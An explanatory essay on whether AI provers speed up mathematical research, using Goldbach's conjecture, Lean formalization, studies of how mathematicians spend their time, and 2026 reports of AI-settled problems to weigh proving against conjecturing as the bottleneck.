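# Can AI speed up mathematical research, and is proving or conjecturing what holds it back?

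## Conjectures, proofs and what would hold research back

Mathematicians try to find out which statements about numbers, shapes and other abstract objects are true, and why. Their best-known product is the theorem, a statement with a proof that derives it step by step from things mathematicians already accept. In 2026 AI systems began to produce many proofs, including some for problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Whether making proofs easier to produce speeds up mathematics depends on what else the research involves and on what counts as faster.

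### One conjecture, from pattern to explanation

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. It takes almost no effort to notice that even numbers such as 8, 12 and 22 are sums of two primes: 8 is 3 + 5, 12 is 5 + 7, and 22 can be written in three ways, as 3 + 19, 5 + 17 and 11 + 11.

Stating a conjecture correctly takes care. The claim "Every whole number above 3 is the sum of two primes" holds from 4 to 10 but fails at 11, because two primes can have an odd sum only if one of them is 2, and the remaining 9 is not prime. The number 11 is a counterexample, a case that shows a general claim to be false. Limiting the claim to even numbers removes such counterexamples and gives the modern form of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach wrote a slightly different version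 in the margin of a letter to Leonhard Euler in June 1742, using three primes instead of two and counting 1 as a prime. Euler replied with the version for even numbers and called it a completely certain theorem, although he could not prove it.

A conjecture is a precise statement that someone has reason to believe but nobody has proved. An open problem is any stated question with no accepted answer; a proof, a disproof or a construction may settle it.

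The next step is testing, which for an even number means subtracting small primes from it in turn until the remainder is prime. Nils Pipping reached 100,000 this way in 1938. Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi later took a computer search to 4 × 10¹⁸, which *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) still gives as the record. There is also a rough argument for why the search never fails. A number near n has about a 1 in ln n chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so an even number n should split into two primes in something like n/(2(ln n)²) ways. For one million that is about 2,600 ways, and the figure keeps growing, so a failure at a much larger number would be very surprising.

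It would be possible, though. A standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number never falls short of the true count up to 10¹⁹. Mathematicians have nevertheless proved that it does fall short near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, which is too large for any computer ever to reach by counting. *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, on plusbeauxjours' personal fact-checking site, recounts this result from the research papers.

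So a proof has to cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, to prove that the sum of any two odd numbers is even, we can write them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are integers. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even whatever a and b are. Nobody has found an argument that covers every case of Goldbach's conjecture.

Mathematicians have not proved Goldbach's conjecture, but they have proved related results. Chen Jingrun showed in 1973 that every even number from some point on is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. In 2013 Harald Helfgott proved the weak Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His general argument works only for very large numbers, so a computation had to cover the rest. *Numerical Verification of the Ternary Goldbach Conjecture up to 8.875e30* (2013) describes a computation that went further than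 the proof needed. It uses a list of primes spaced so that every odd number in the range is within 4 × 10¹⁸ of a smaller prime on the list. Subtracting that prime leaves an even number that the earlier search had already shown to be the sum of two primes. The earlier search did not settle the original conjecture, but it helped prove the weak one.

Another variant of Goldbach's conjecture replaces primes with numbers that have an odd count of prime factors, such as 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of two of these, provided that the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. That hypothesis, unproved at the time, concerns functions that govern how evenly the primes spread out. His result is a conditional theorem, meaning that its proof assumes an unproved conjecture. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a sensational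 Chinese press report, relays a user's announcement that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had removed both the "sufficiently large" condition and the need to assume the hypothesis, with a proof that passed a computer check. If the announcement is right, an AI has made a conditional theorem unconditional, though Goldbach's conjecture itself remains unproved.

Then somebody has to check the proof. Helfgott submitted his to a book series, which accepted it, and he then undertook major changes that the referee had suggested. Mathematicians accept the result today, relying on other people's reading of the proof.

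The last stage is explaining why a statement is true. Mathematicians want to know which properties of the primes make it true, because they can use that understanding on the next problem. The estimate of 2,600 ways is a decent explanation of why Goldbach's conjecture ought to hold, but it doesn't prove the conjecture. A proof may also establish a statement without helping readers understand why it is true.

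Few projects go through these stages in order. In *AI for Mathematics*, Ju and Dong (2026) describe conjecturing as a slow cycle of guessing at a relationship, attempting a proof and refining the guess. A failed proof often shows that the statement was slightly wrong.

### Formal proofs and automated provers

The proof about odd numbers above is an informal proof, which is written in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers to check. A formal proof is written in a computer language so that a program can check every step. Most AI-made formal proofs are now in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Lean users share a library called Mathlib, which holds definitions and theorems already written in Lean, so they don't have to redefine basic concepts such as prime numbers. Formalization means translating an informal statement or proof into a language like Lean, and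 autoformalization means using AI to do it.

With Mathlib at hand, Goldbach's conjecture takes two lines:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
```

In English, the statement is that every even natural number n greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, p and q. The proof would have to come after this statement.

A program checks a formal proof by confirming that each step follows, under a fixed list of rules, from the axioms, earlier steps or theorems in the library. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel does this. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the kernel, an older type of software that applies rules literally, with modern AI models, which are statistical. Checking requires no insight. For the odd numbers, the kernel only has to confirm that 2a + 1 matches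 the definition of "odd" and that the rearrangement obeys the laws of arithmetic.

Finding the proof is hard because every step allows many legal moves and nothing marks the useful ones. Suppose a proof has 30 steps, with 10 choices at each. A machine that tried a billion sequences a second would need some 30 trillion years to try all 10³⁰, while checking the right one means looking at only 30 steps. Ju and Dong identify this combinatorial explosion as the obstacle that stopped most of the older symbolic programs. If good judgement about which moves look promising cut the choices at each step from 10 to 2, the same machine would finish in about a second. Human mathematicians get such judgement from experience, and neural networks get it from training.

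An automated prover is an AI system that takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof or a disproof without step-by-step human help. Some provers write informal proofs, and others write formal ones that a software checker can verify. Avigad notes in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) that many move between the two, to draw on the ordinary literature and also have the checker confirm that the proof is correct.

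That signal covers only the statement in the file, and people still have to check that it is the statement they meant. Omitting "2 < n" from the Lean version of Goldbach makes the claim false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. A prover could then return a valid disproof that has no bearing on Goldbach. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, describes a worse possibility, in which someone redefines a symbol so that the theorem becomes trivially true.

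### Three senses of "bottlenecked on proving"

A bottleneck is the task that limits how fast the whole process can go, so speeding up the other tasks gains little. The claim that proving is the bottleneck in mathematics can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often isn't evidence for the others.

It may be a claim about hours: proving takes up most of the working time. Diaries or surveys could settle that.

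The claim that proving holds research back may mean that, until someone finds a missing proof, later work cannot start or can only produce theorems that assume the unproved statement. The way to measure this is to count those conditional theorems and the projects that people have shelved.

The claim that proving holds research back may instead mean that proofs would still be scarce even if good questions, computers, assistants, referees and attentive readers were all plentiful. Time diaries can't show this, because mathematicians mostly choose problems they have some hope of solving and so spend little or no time on the hopeless ones.

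Whether proving is the bottleneck depends on how it is measured, as an invented example shows. Three mathematicians have 3,000 research hours a year between them. They spend 600 proving six modest theorems and the other 2,400 reading, choosing questions, computing examples, checking and writing. They also have forty well-tested conjectures that nobody knows how to attack. Measured by hours, proving is not their bottleneck. It takes a fifth of their time, so a machine that did it instantly would let them produce the same six theorems in 2,400 hours, a speed-up of 1.25. Proving also isn't holding up other work, because none depends on the forty conjectures. Measured by scarcity, proving is the bottleneck, because the conjectures lack only proofs and extra assistants would not supply them. A machine that proved all forty would give the group forty theorems instead of the usual six, but reading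 them and writing them up would be a serious problem.

In a different case, the drawer is empty and the group spends 1,800 of its 3,000 hours on long, routine calculations that any competent assistant could do and that nobody is waiting for. Proving is then the bottleneck by hours, but not in either of the other senses.

The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics until November 2026, showed another combination of hours, waiting and scarcity. In May, *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) reported that hardly anyone was working on it, so it took up almost no hours. Yet by waiting and by scarcity, the field lacked the proof. Hundreds of theorems carried the words "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", by plusbeauxjours' account, and the statement had been ready since 1859.

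A forecaster who expects little from AI provers because mathematicians spend most of their time on other things is relying only on how mathematicians spend their time, and so is one who expects a great deal because mathematicians spend their days proving.

### Three things that could speed up

"Acceleration" is just as hard to define. The number of theorems is the easiest thing to count and also the easiest to inflate. The Goldbach search tested even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and each test established a small theorem, that the number is the sum of two primes. Counting these about two billion billion theorems would rank the search among the most productive projects in history, so a count is useful only if someone first decides which theorems to include.

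The time taken to settle a given problem is a better measure in one respect, because somebody chose the problem before the answer was known. Helfgott proved the weak Goldbach conjecture 271 years after Goldbach's letter, and the strong conjecture has been open for 284 years. A prover could greatly shorten such times while barely changing the number of theorems, since each famous problem adds only one to the total.

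Many mathematicians regard growth in understanding as the point of their work, though nobody knows how to measure it well. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians were not trying to meet "some abstract production quota", and he measured success by whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics. In Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"*, however, a mathematician with 45 years' experience writes that over the past century his colleagues came to attach more prestige to solving a problem than to understanding the solution. Digestion is the work of turning a correct proof into something people can understand, explain and reuse.

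Avigad describes a case in which the three measures diverge. Maryna Viazovska had proved which arrangement of spheres is the densest in eight dimensions, and in 2024 a small group began to formalize her proof. In early 2026 a company, Math Inc., finished the formalization with its prover Gauss. This added to the stock of formal proofs but settled no problem sooner, because Viazovska had already settled this one and nobody doubted her proof. Avigad calls the formalization, on its own, "close to worthless", because the group had wanted to revisit the mathematics, understand it better and build a library for later work.

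Even new results differ in how much they add to understanding, and a chart of problems solved would show little of this difference. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney gives two examples, which Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) takes from a Guardian article. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial map can undo another. He had found it after a weekend's work with AI. Mathematicians understood it quickly, and it showed that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. Enormous progress followed a month later on Hadamard matrices, square grids of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, but there was no indication of how anyone had arrived at it.

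### The position in December 2026

Provers have now settled problems that had been open for decades or longer, so people can observe the effect of plentiful proofs. The newsletter Understanding AI starts its timeline in May, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a question about how often one distance can recur among points in a plane. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, followed in September, and OpenAI released some 700 results in October. On 20 November Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no human yet fully understands the proof.

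## How mathematicians' research time is spent

There is little evidence on how mathematicians divide their working hours. Researchers have classified the comments in one online discussion and a hundred questions from a website, and have interviewed seventy mathematicians. None of these three studies measured hours, but together they give some idea of what the work consists of.

### Comments in one discussion

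In July 2011 Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, posted a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad on his blog and invited readers to solve it together in the comments. Mini-Polymath 3, as this was called, was a small version of the Polymath projects, in which mathematicians work on open problems in public. The problem starts with a finite set of points in the plane, no three of them on one line. A line through one of the points turns clockwise around it until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and the process continues forever. Participants had to prove that some starting point and line make every point a pivot infinitely often.

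Twenty-seven people solved a problem about points and lines in 74 minutes, with 174 comments. *Seventy four minutes of mathematics* (Pease and Martin, 2012) analysed the discussion, and *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013) reported how the comments divided by main activity. Examples, such as a request for any line that keeps cycling without visiting all the points, made up 33%. Conjectures, such as the suggestion that any starting point and line might do, made up 20%. Only 14% dealt with the proof itself, and another 10% introduced concepts, such as a name for the order in which the other points appear around a given one. The remaining 23% were cross-references, clarifications and friendly remarks. Martin and Pease also give 24% as the share that developed the final proof, which matches the proof and concept comments combined.

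These shares are not very stable. For *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018), one co-author sorted the same discussion again, putting each comment in exactly one category. The categories came out almost equal, with 20.3% examples, 21.2% conjectures, and 19.5% each for concepts, proof and everything else. In the original coding, Pease and Martin together had put ten comments in more than one category. That is too few to explain a drop of 13 percentage points in examples, so the two codings must also differ in judgement or in the comments they cover. The 2018 paper gives the original total as 147 comments, not 174, and its own percentages fit a total of 118.

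Even if every comment were coded correctly, the results would show how many comments of each type were posted, not how many hours went into each type of work. A one-line comment that took twenty minutes of thought counts as much as a smiley face. The participants also didn't have to choose a question, search the literature or write a paper, and they knew in advance that the statement was true and had a fairly elementary proof.

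The 14% is also easy to misread because it measures only how much of the search for a proof consists of proof steps. Tao had fixed the statement to be proved before anyone commented, so an automated prover given the same problem would have replaced the whole discussion, including the examples and side conjectures. A forecaster needs to know how much of research consists of searching for proofs, which the 14% doesn't measure.

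### Questions on a website

For *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?* (2013), Martin and Pease sampled 100 questions from MathOverflow, a website where research mathematicians ask each other questions. The sample came from July 2010 and April 2011 and covered only group theory, the algebra of symmetry. In 36% of the questions, the user asked whether, or under what conditions, a statement is true. In another 28%, the user described an object and asked what was already known about it, and in 14%, the user asked for an example. The rest included requests for formulas, references and alternative proofs.

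One question from 2010 shows how much of this work is getting the statement right. A finite group is never the union of the conjugates (copies of a certain kind) of one smaller group inside it. A user asked whether the same holds for infinite groups. One person soon replied that the infinite case reduces easily to the finite one, and months later another wrote out the proof. Meanwhile, other users had noticed that "the infinite case" could mean something different, and that the claim then has a counterexample. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument*, which retells the exchange, treats the proof as secondary to working out how the possible questions relate.

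The answers give some evidence about reading, which hardly came up in the olympiad discussion. Martin and Pease found citations to the literature in 56% of the responses. Sometimes the questioner had missed a paper, and sometimes the result followed from a paper that didn't state it. Explicit examples appeared in 34% of the responses, and somebody acknowledged a mistake in 37% of the discussions. About 90% of the questions got a full or partial answer.

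That success rate also suggests that the sample is unrepresentative, because users learn to post questions that a colleague can answer quickly. A calculation that takes three months never appears. Martin and Pease saw few new concepts on MathOverflow, although they regard forming concepts as a large part of developing new mathematics. They consider it an open question whether online work resembles the rest of mathematics. Tao has suggested that Polymath differs little from ordinary research in its broad principles, but *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) treats that as something still to be studied.

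### What mathematicians told an interviewer

Leone Burton, of the University of Birmingham, interviewed seventy research mathematicians about how they come to know mathematics. Only four said they worked entirely alone. Those who collaborated gave thirteen reasons, including that a partner helps rule out bad ideas sooner. Burton asked about beliefs and habits, so her interviews don't show what share of time went to each task. They do suggest that mathematicians spend a lot of their research time talking to other people. That time is hard to divide by task, because an hour at a blackboard with a colleague may include proving, checking and teaching.

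Time spent writing is even harder to estimate. WAC Clearinghouse's *We are what we write*, a research proposal, identified only one small study that directly examined mathematicians as writers, by Burton and Candia Morgan. Their analysis of the style of 53 papers by Burton's interviewees doesn't show how long the papers took to write.

### How long conjectures wait

The time a conjecture stays open is different from the hours people spend working on it. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020), Bergal estimated how long conjectures typically stay open. Bergal wrote it for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In 2014 the group had collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were proposed and settled, and it updated the list in 2020.

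Many of the conjectures were still open, so their full waiting times were unknown, but leaving them out would make waits look too short. Bergal used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics, which counts each open conjecture up to its current age. Suppose someone settles one of ten conjectures after 20 years, leaving 90% open. Three others are still open but only 30 years old, so they drop out of the calculation at 30 years. Someone settles one of the remaining six after 50 years. The estimated share still open at that point is 0.9 × 5/6, or 75%.

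The resulting curve was close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, so the share of conjectures still open after t years is about 2^(−t/117). That gives 94% after ten years, 55% after a century and 19% after 284 years, the present age of Goldbach's conjecture. On this curve, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being solved each year, whatever its age. One would expect that chance to fall with age, because easier conjectures should be solved first. Perhaps the growing number of mathematicians offset this, or perhaps the data are too sparse to show it.

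Bergal lists serious biases in the sample. Difficult conjectures become famous, which makes the wait for a solution look longer than it usually is. Old conjectures may be more likely to be remembered if they were solved, which makes the wait look shorter. The figure is almost certainly far too high for everyday conjectures, because one that a colleague settles within a month is unlikely to get a Wikipedia article.

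A less famous case comes from the theory of Banach spaces, which are spaces, often with infinitely many dimensions, whose vectors have lengths. Kevin Beanland wanted to extend a method for handling whole families of operators at once, but the extension required a certain auxiliary space to have a basis, a kind of coordinate system. In June 2016 he asked about one special case on MathOverflow. Bill Johnson settled it, and the extension then worked for that case. The general question stayed open until 2026, when an AI system produced a proof. Proving was the bottleneck here because the later work was ready except for one theorem and had to wait for it.

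The AI Impacts data end before any of this year's results. At the fitted rate, a list of 100 open conjectures would lose about one every twenty months. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists several famous questions that people using AI claimed to have settled in 2026. They include the Jacobian conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, and Heinz Hopf's 1947 question about whether a six-dimensional sphere can carry a complex structure, a way of describing it locally with complex numbers. Liu reports that experts found the proposed answer to Hopf's question plausible but were still examining it in November. The 117 years are therefore best read as a baseline for mathematics before strong AI provers existed.

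### Projects in which AI did much of the proving

Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Paul Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI models are dramatically changing how mathematicians do research. The only evidence of how they spend their time now comes from people who chose to describe their own projects, and those whose attempts failed have less reason to do so.

The most detailed account is *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* by Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026). They gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro five open problems about Banach spaces, including Beanland's general question: two from Tomasz Kania, two from Beanland and one from Antonio Acuaviva. Nobody gave the model intermediate steps. Its raw output was essentially correct for four of the problems, but the two mathematicians still had to correct small errors, fix imprecise or misattributed citations, and fill in steps labelled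 "immediate".

The fifth problem took far more work. The model's draft had the right overall plan and most of the details, but it only sketched some parts and used terms before defining them. Completing the proof meant reorganising the draft and making the sketched arguments precise. The finished version fills about 50 pages of the paper, while the other four together fill about 53.

Acuaviva and Acuaviva say that verification, not proof generation, was one of the project's main bottlenecks. For Kania's first problem, the model produced two quite different proofs. Acuaviva and Acuaviva checked and printed one, but the other is on the project website because nobody has checked it thoroughly enough. They also chose Banach spaces because they could check the output in that field, so the supply of competent readers limited the project from the start.

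In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026), who study the theory of machine learning, describe a different division of labour. In the summer of 2025 they wrote a mathematical paper in three weeks with AI agents, supplying high-level sketches that the tools turned into rigorous proofs. They estimate that the paper would normally have taken months. If that means three months, the tools cut the time by about three-quarters, so either filling in proofs normally takes up most of such a project or the tools also helped with other tasks. Three months is a guess, though, because nobody wrote this paper without AI.

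Some reports cover only the time spent on proofs. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers twice saw a model solve, on its first attempt, a problem he had already spent considerable time on. Liu gives running times for proving agents that he and his collaborators built. One took 44 minutes to prove a result about algebraic groups, another took about five days on a combinatorics problem, and other cases took 5 and 20 hours. These are selected successes, and the running times exclude the time people spent posing the problems and reading the answers. Still, if five days is typical of the slower cases, the running time is already short compared with an ordinary research project.

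In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité describes his daily use of AI models. He asks them for references, explanations, code, counterexamples and proofs. When an argument looks promising, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. Their objections save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, since models tend to make related mistakes. Liu gives a supporting example in which three leading systems went over a piece of number theory for twelve rounds without finding an error, and then a specialised checking agent found one.

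Idrissi has also begun to work through years of notes on ideas he had put aside for later. This makes the effect of AI hard to see in a time diary. A mathematician who saves ten hours on one proof may spend them on a question they would otherwise not have worked on, so the time recorded for proving may not change.

AI helps with more than proofs. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, worked with two other mathematicians and two Google researchers on a problem related to his own research. He told Scientific American that Google's model "really did lead us to new ideas". Anyone recording how the team spent its time would have had to decide whether to count those ideas as proving or as something else.

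### Why proving and conjecturing run together

The same difficulty arises without AI. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* reproduces a solution Gowers presented in a 2012 lecture. The problem is to find the 500th digit after the decimal point of (√2 + √3)²⁰¹². Multiplying it out by hand is impractical, so Gowers first asked which numbers would make the question easy, and guessed that this one might be very close to such a number. He tried a small case, squaring √2 + √3 to get 5 + 2√6, which didn't help. Then he noticed that (√3 − √2)² is 5 − 2√6, so the two squares add up to 10.

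The same cancellation works for the 2012th powers, so their sum is a whole number. Since (√3 − √2)²⁰¹² is less than 1/10⁵⁰³, the original number is less than 1/10⁵⁰³ below a whole number. Its first 503 decimals are therefore all 9, and the answer is 9.

While finding the solution in the previous paragraph, Gowers also tested a case, hit a dead end and conjectured that the number is close to an integer. A textbook would print only the solution. Somebody keeping a diary of the work would have recorded it all as proving.

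Failed proofs can also change the statement being proved. The philosopher Imre Lakatos worked this out from the history of Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The formula says that corners minus edges plus faces always equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Mathematicians could abandon the formula, restrict it to solids without holes, or tighten the definition of "polyhedron" to exclude the frame. Other counterexamples pointed to a faulty step in the proof, and repairing that step changed the theorem. Lakatos concluded that how people discover a conjecture shapes its proof, and that ideas for the proof shape what they try to prove.

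Something similar happened within minutes in Mini-Polymath 3. Several participants pictured the turning line as a windmill sail, extending from the pivot in only one direction, and found counterexamples based on that picture. An equilateral triangle with a point at its centre exposed the misunderstanding. A coder would classify the triangle as an example, but it also corrected the group's understanding of the statement they were trying to prove.

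Proving a fixed statement can require new theory. Physics World gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The statement was more than 300 years old and needed no further work, but Andrew Wiles had to develop many new tools to prove it. He spent those years both proving and building concepts, so any split of the time between the two is partly a matter of convention.

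The convention can change the numbers considerably. A mathematician might do 40 hours of research in a week and record 20 as proving, including 5 spent working out from a failed step what the statement should have been. Proving takes up 50% of her research time if those 5 hours count as proving and 37.5% if they don't. Acuaviva and Acuaviva expect a model's failed proof attempts to be informative too, but somebody would have to read them to learn from them.

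### Rough shares

In the table below, proving includes all the work between fixing a statement and having a first complete proof, because that is the work an automated prover takes over. The shares of hours are estimates based on judgement for a pure mathematician working without such a prover, and they exclude teaching and administration. The shares of comments are measured, but they cover only the search for one proof, not research as a whole.

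The range for reading is wide because the MathOverflow answers often relied on the literature, while a project in a new area may have little to read. Checking includes refereeing, which Martin and Pease described in 2013 as a widely recognised bottleneck, but most of that delay is waiting, so checking may still take few hours of work. Proving takes 60% of the time if every other task takes its lowest share, and might take 25% for somebody who mainly builds theory. The range for proving matters most for any forecast, because a tool that proved results instantly would save between 25% and 60% of the hours.

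| Task | Share of | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions and forming conjectures | research hours | 5% | 20% | judgement |
| Testing conjectures on examples | research hours | 5% | 15% | judgement |
| Proving a fixed statement | research hours | 25% | 60% | judgement |
| – examples tried along the way | comments | 20% | 33% | measured |
| – side conjectures | comments | 20% | 21% | measured |
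| – steps and strategies of the proof | comments | 14% | 20% | measured |
| – new concepts | comments | 10% | 20% | measured |
| – everything else | comments | 20% | 23% | measured |
| Defining concepts and building theory | research hours | 5% | 15% | judgement |
| Reading other people's work | research hours | 10% | 30% | judgement |
| Checking proofs, one's own and others' | research hours | 5% | 15% | judgement |
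| Writing | research hours | 10% | 20% | judgement |

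## Choosing questions and forming conjectures

Mathematicians probably spend a small share of their research hours choosing questions and forming conjectures, but a bad choice can waste all the other hours. If automated provers make proofs plentiful, mathematicians may run short of good statements to prove. That depends on where good conjectures come from and whether machines can supply them too.

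### Where conjectures come from

Some conjectures come from tables of data. In the 1790s Carl Friedrich Gauss studied lists of primes and noticed that about 1 in ln n numbers near n is prime, the pattern behind the rough argument for Goldbach's conjecture. His guess became the prime number theorem, which others proved a century later. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) places Gauss's guess in the same tradition as a famous conjecture of the 1960s, which Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer found in computer data on elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations.

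Other conjectures come from similarities between distant fields. In 1978 John McKay noticed that 196,884, a coefficient of a central function in the theory of modular forms, is one more than 196,883, the smallest number of dimensions in which a huge symmetry group called the monster can act non-trivially. The next coefficient, 21,493,760, is also a sum of the monster's dimensions: 1 + 196,883 + 21,296,876. McKay's observation grew into the monstrous moonshine conjecture. *Mathematical conjecture generation using machine intelligence* (2023) gives the observation as an example of a link between seemingly unrelated parts of mathematics.

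A heuristic model can suggest a precise formula. In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood estimated the number of twin primes, pairs of primes two apart such as 11 and 13, by treating the primes as if they were chosen at random. If p and p + 2 had independent chances of being prime, there would be about 6,250 pairs below one million. But the chances are not independent. When p is odd, p + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate. The chance that neither number is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, rather than the 4/9 that independence would give, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Correcting in the same way for every prime gives a combined factor of about 1.32 and a prediction of about 8,250 pairs, compared with a true count of 8,169.

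Generalizing a theorem is riskier. Euler knew that two cubes never add up to a cube, and guessed that it takes at least four fourth powers to make a fourth power, five fifth powers to make a fifth power, and so on. Nobody disproved the guess for almost two hundred years, until a computer search in 1966 found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

A failed proof can point to a new question. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that used an enlarged number system. He assumed that numbers in that system factor into primes in only one way, as whole numbers do. Ernst Kummer had already found that this can fail, and he worked out for which prime exponents he could still rescue the argument. Mathematicians now call these exponents regular primes and conjecture that there are infinitely many, making up about 61% of all primes.

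### True statements are cheap

A program can produce theorems without limit. The number n² + n is even for every whole number n, because it equals n(n + 1) and one of two neighbouring numbers is even. Adding an even number cannot change that, so a program with a counter could print:

- n² + n + 2 is even for every n.
- n² + n + 4 is even for every n.
- n² + n + 6 is even for every n.

It could go on forever, and it would soon reach true statements that were new in the literal sense that nobody had written them down before.

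A good conjecture should not already be known, even in other words, and an expert shouldn't be able to settle it in an afternoon. It should also be surprising and have consequences. The printed list meets none of these criteria beyond literal novelty. Difficulty alone isn't enough either. The claim that the decimal digits of π somewhere contain a million sevens in a row is probably true, since random digits would contain such a run, and it looks extremely hard to prove. But it surprises nobody, and little would follow from it.

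Language models produce many statements that fail these tests. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) describes a system that used several models to propose 792 conjectures about soluble groups, a class of algebraic structures. About 420 were distinct, and computer tests found counterexamples to all but 40 of those. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) presents a system that generated over 12,000 formal statements from 40 Mathlib files. About 3,700 were valid and passed a triviality filter, but the filter only removes statements that a standard automatic tactic can prove, so an ordinary textbook exercise could pass it.

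Das's own system, HypothesiX, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to generate 78 conjectures about primes. She argues that one set of them goes some way towards passing the Birch test, a proposed standard that requires a machine to discover, without human intervention, a definite structure important enough to start new research. The main conjecture bounds the number of twin prime pairs up to x. The primes up to x are grouped by their remainder on division by a number Q, which must be a multiple of 6 with no repeated prime factor. Each remainder r for which neither r nor r + 2 shares a factor with Q contributes the smaller of the two counts for r and r + 2. The conjecture is that, for every such Q and every x of at least 7, the number of twin pairs is at most 2 more than the sum of these smaller counts.

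For Q = 6 this is nearly obvious. Every twin pair after 3 and 5 consists of a prime with remainder 5 and a prime with remainder 1, so there can't be many more pairs than primes of either sort. The general statement is false, although Das checked Q = 30 and Q = 210 for x up to a million and writes that current methods cannot prove it. It fails for Q = 330 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 11 and x = 13. The three twin pairs in this range are (3, 5), (5, 7) and (11, 13). Each contains a prime factor of 330, so none of them counts towards the sum, which is 0, and the conjecture would require 3 to be at most 2. Das does prove a weaker inequality in which the constant may depend on Q, but the false conjecture shows the risk of letting the builder of a system judge its conjectures.

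### Early programs and their rules of interest

Programmers have tried to automate such judgements since the 1970s. Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, or AM, stored each concept as a short program and used hundreds of rules of thumb to modify concepts and rate the results. It kept a list of tasks and always worked on the one with the highest rating. One rule was to look at the extreme cases of an interesting operation. When AM applied this rule to the operation that lists a number's divisors, it looked at numbers with very few divisors and so found the primes. Lenat claimed that AM went on to rediscover Goldbach's conjecture and the theorem that whole numbers factor into primes in only one way.

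Critics replied that Lenat had read too much into the output. Some of the published rules relied on undefined terms such as "structurally similar". Another rule raised the priority of any task involving something the user had recently mentioned, so Lenat could steer AM without meaning to. He later conceded that any system that generated enough short programs would produce some that an observer could interpret as sophisticated concepts. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, considers it still unresolved how a machine can invent concepts its designers did not specify.

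Simon Colton's program HR, named after Hardy and Ramanujan, built new concepts by applying a few operations to old ones. It scored how interesting each concept was, with higher scores for those that had short definitions, applied to enough of the stored examples and sorted those examples in an unusual way. One of its concepts was a number divisible by the number of its divisors. For example, 9 has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and is divisible by 3. HR produced the conjecture that every odd number of this kind is a perfect square.

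HR's conjecture is neat and true, but it fails two of the tests. It is easy to prove. If an odd number is divisible by its number of divisors, that count must also be odd. Divisors come in pairs that multiply to the original number, such as 2 and 6 for 12, so the count can be odd only if one divisor pairs with itself, which makes the number a square. Colton also learned later that two mathematicians had defined these numbers in 1990.

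Alison Pease and her colleagues, working with Colton, extended HR so that several copies could look for flaws in each other's conjectures. The new version arrived at Goldbach's conjecture by excluding 2, a counterexample it had found to an earlier version of the statement. This is an impressive model of how mathematicians revise statements, but Goldbach and Euler had discussed the conjecture more than 250 years earlier.

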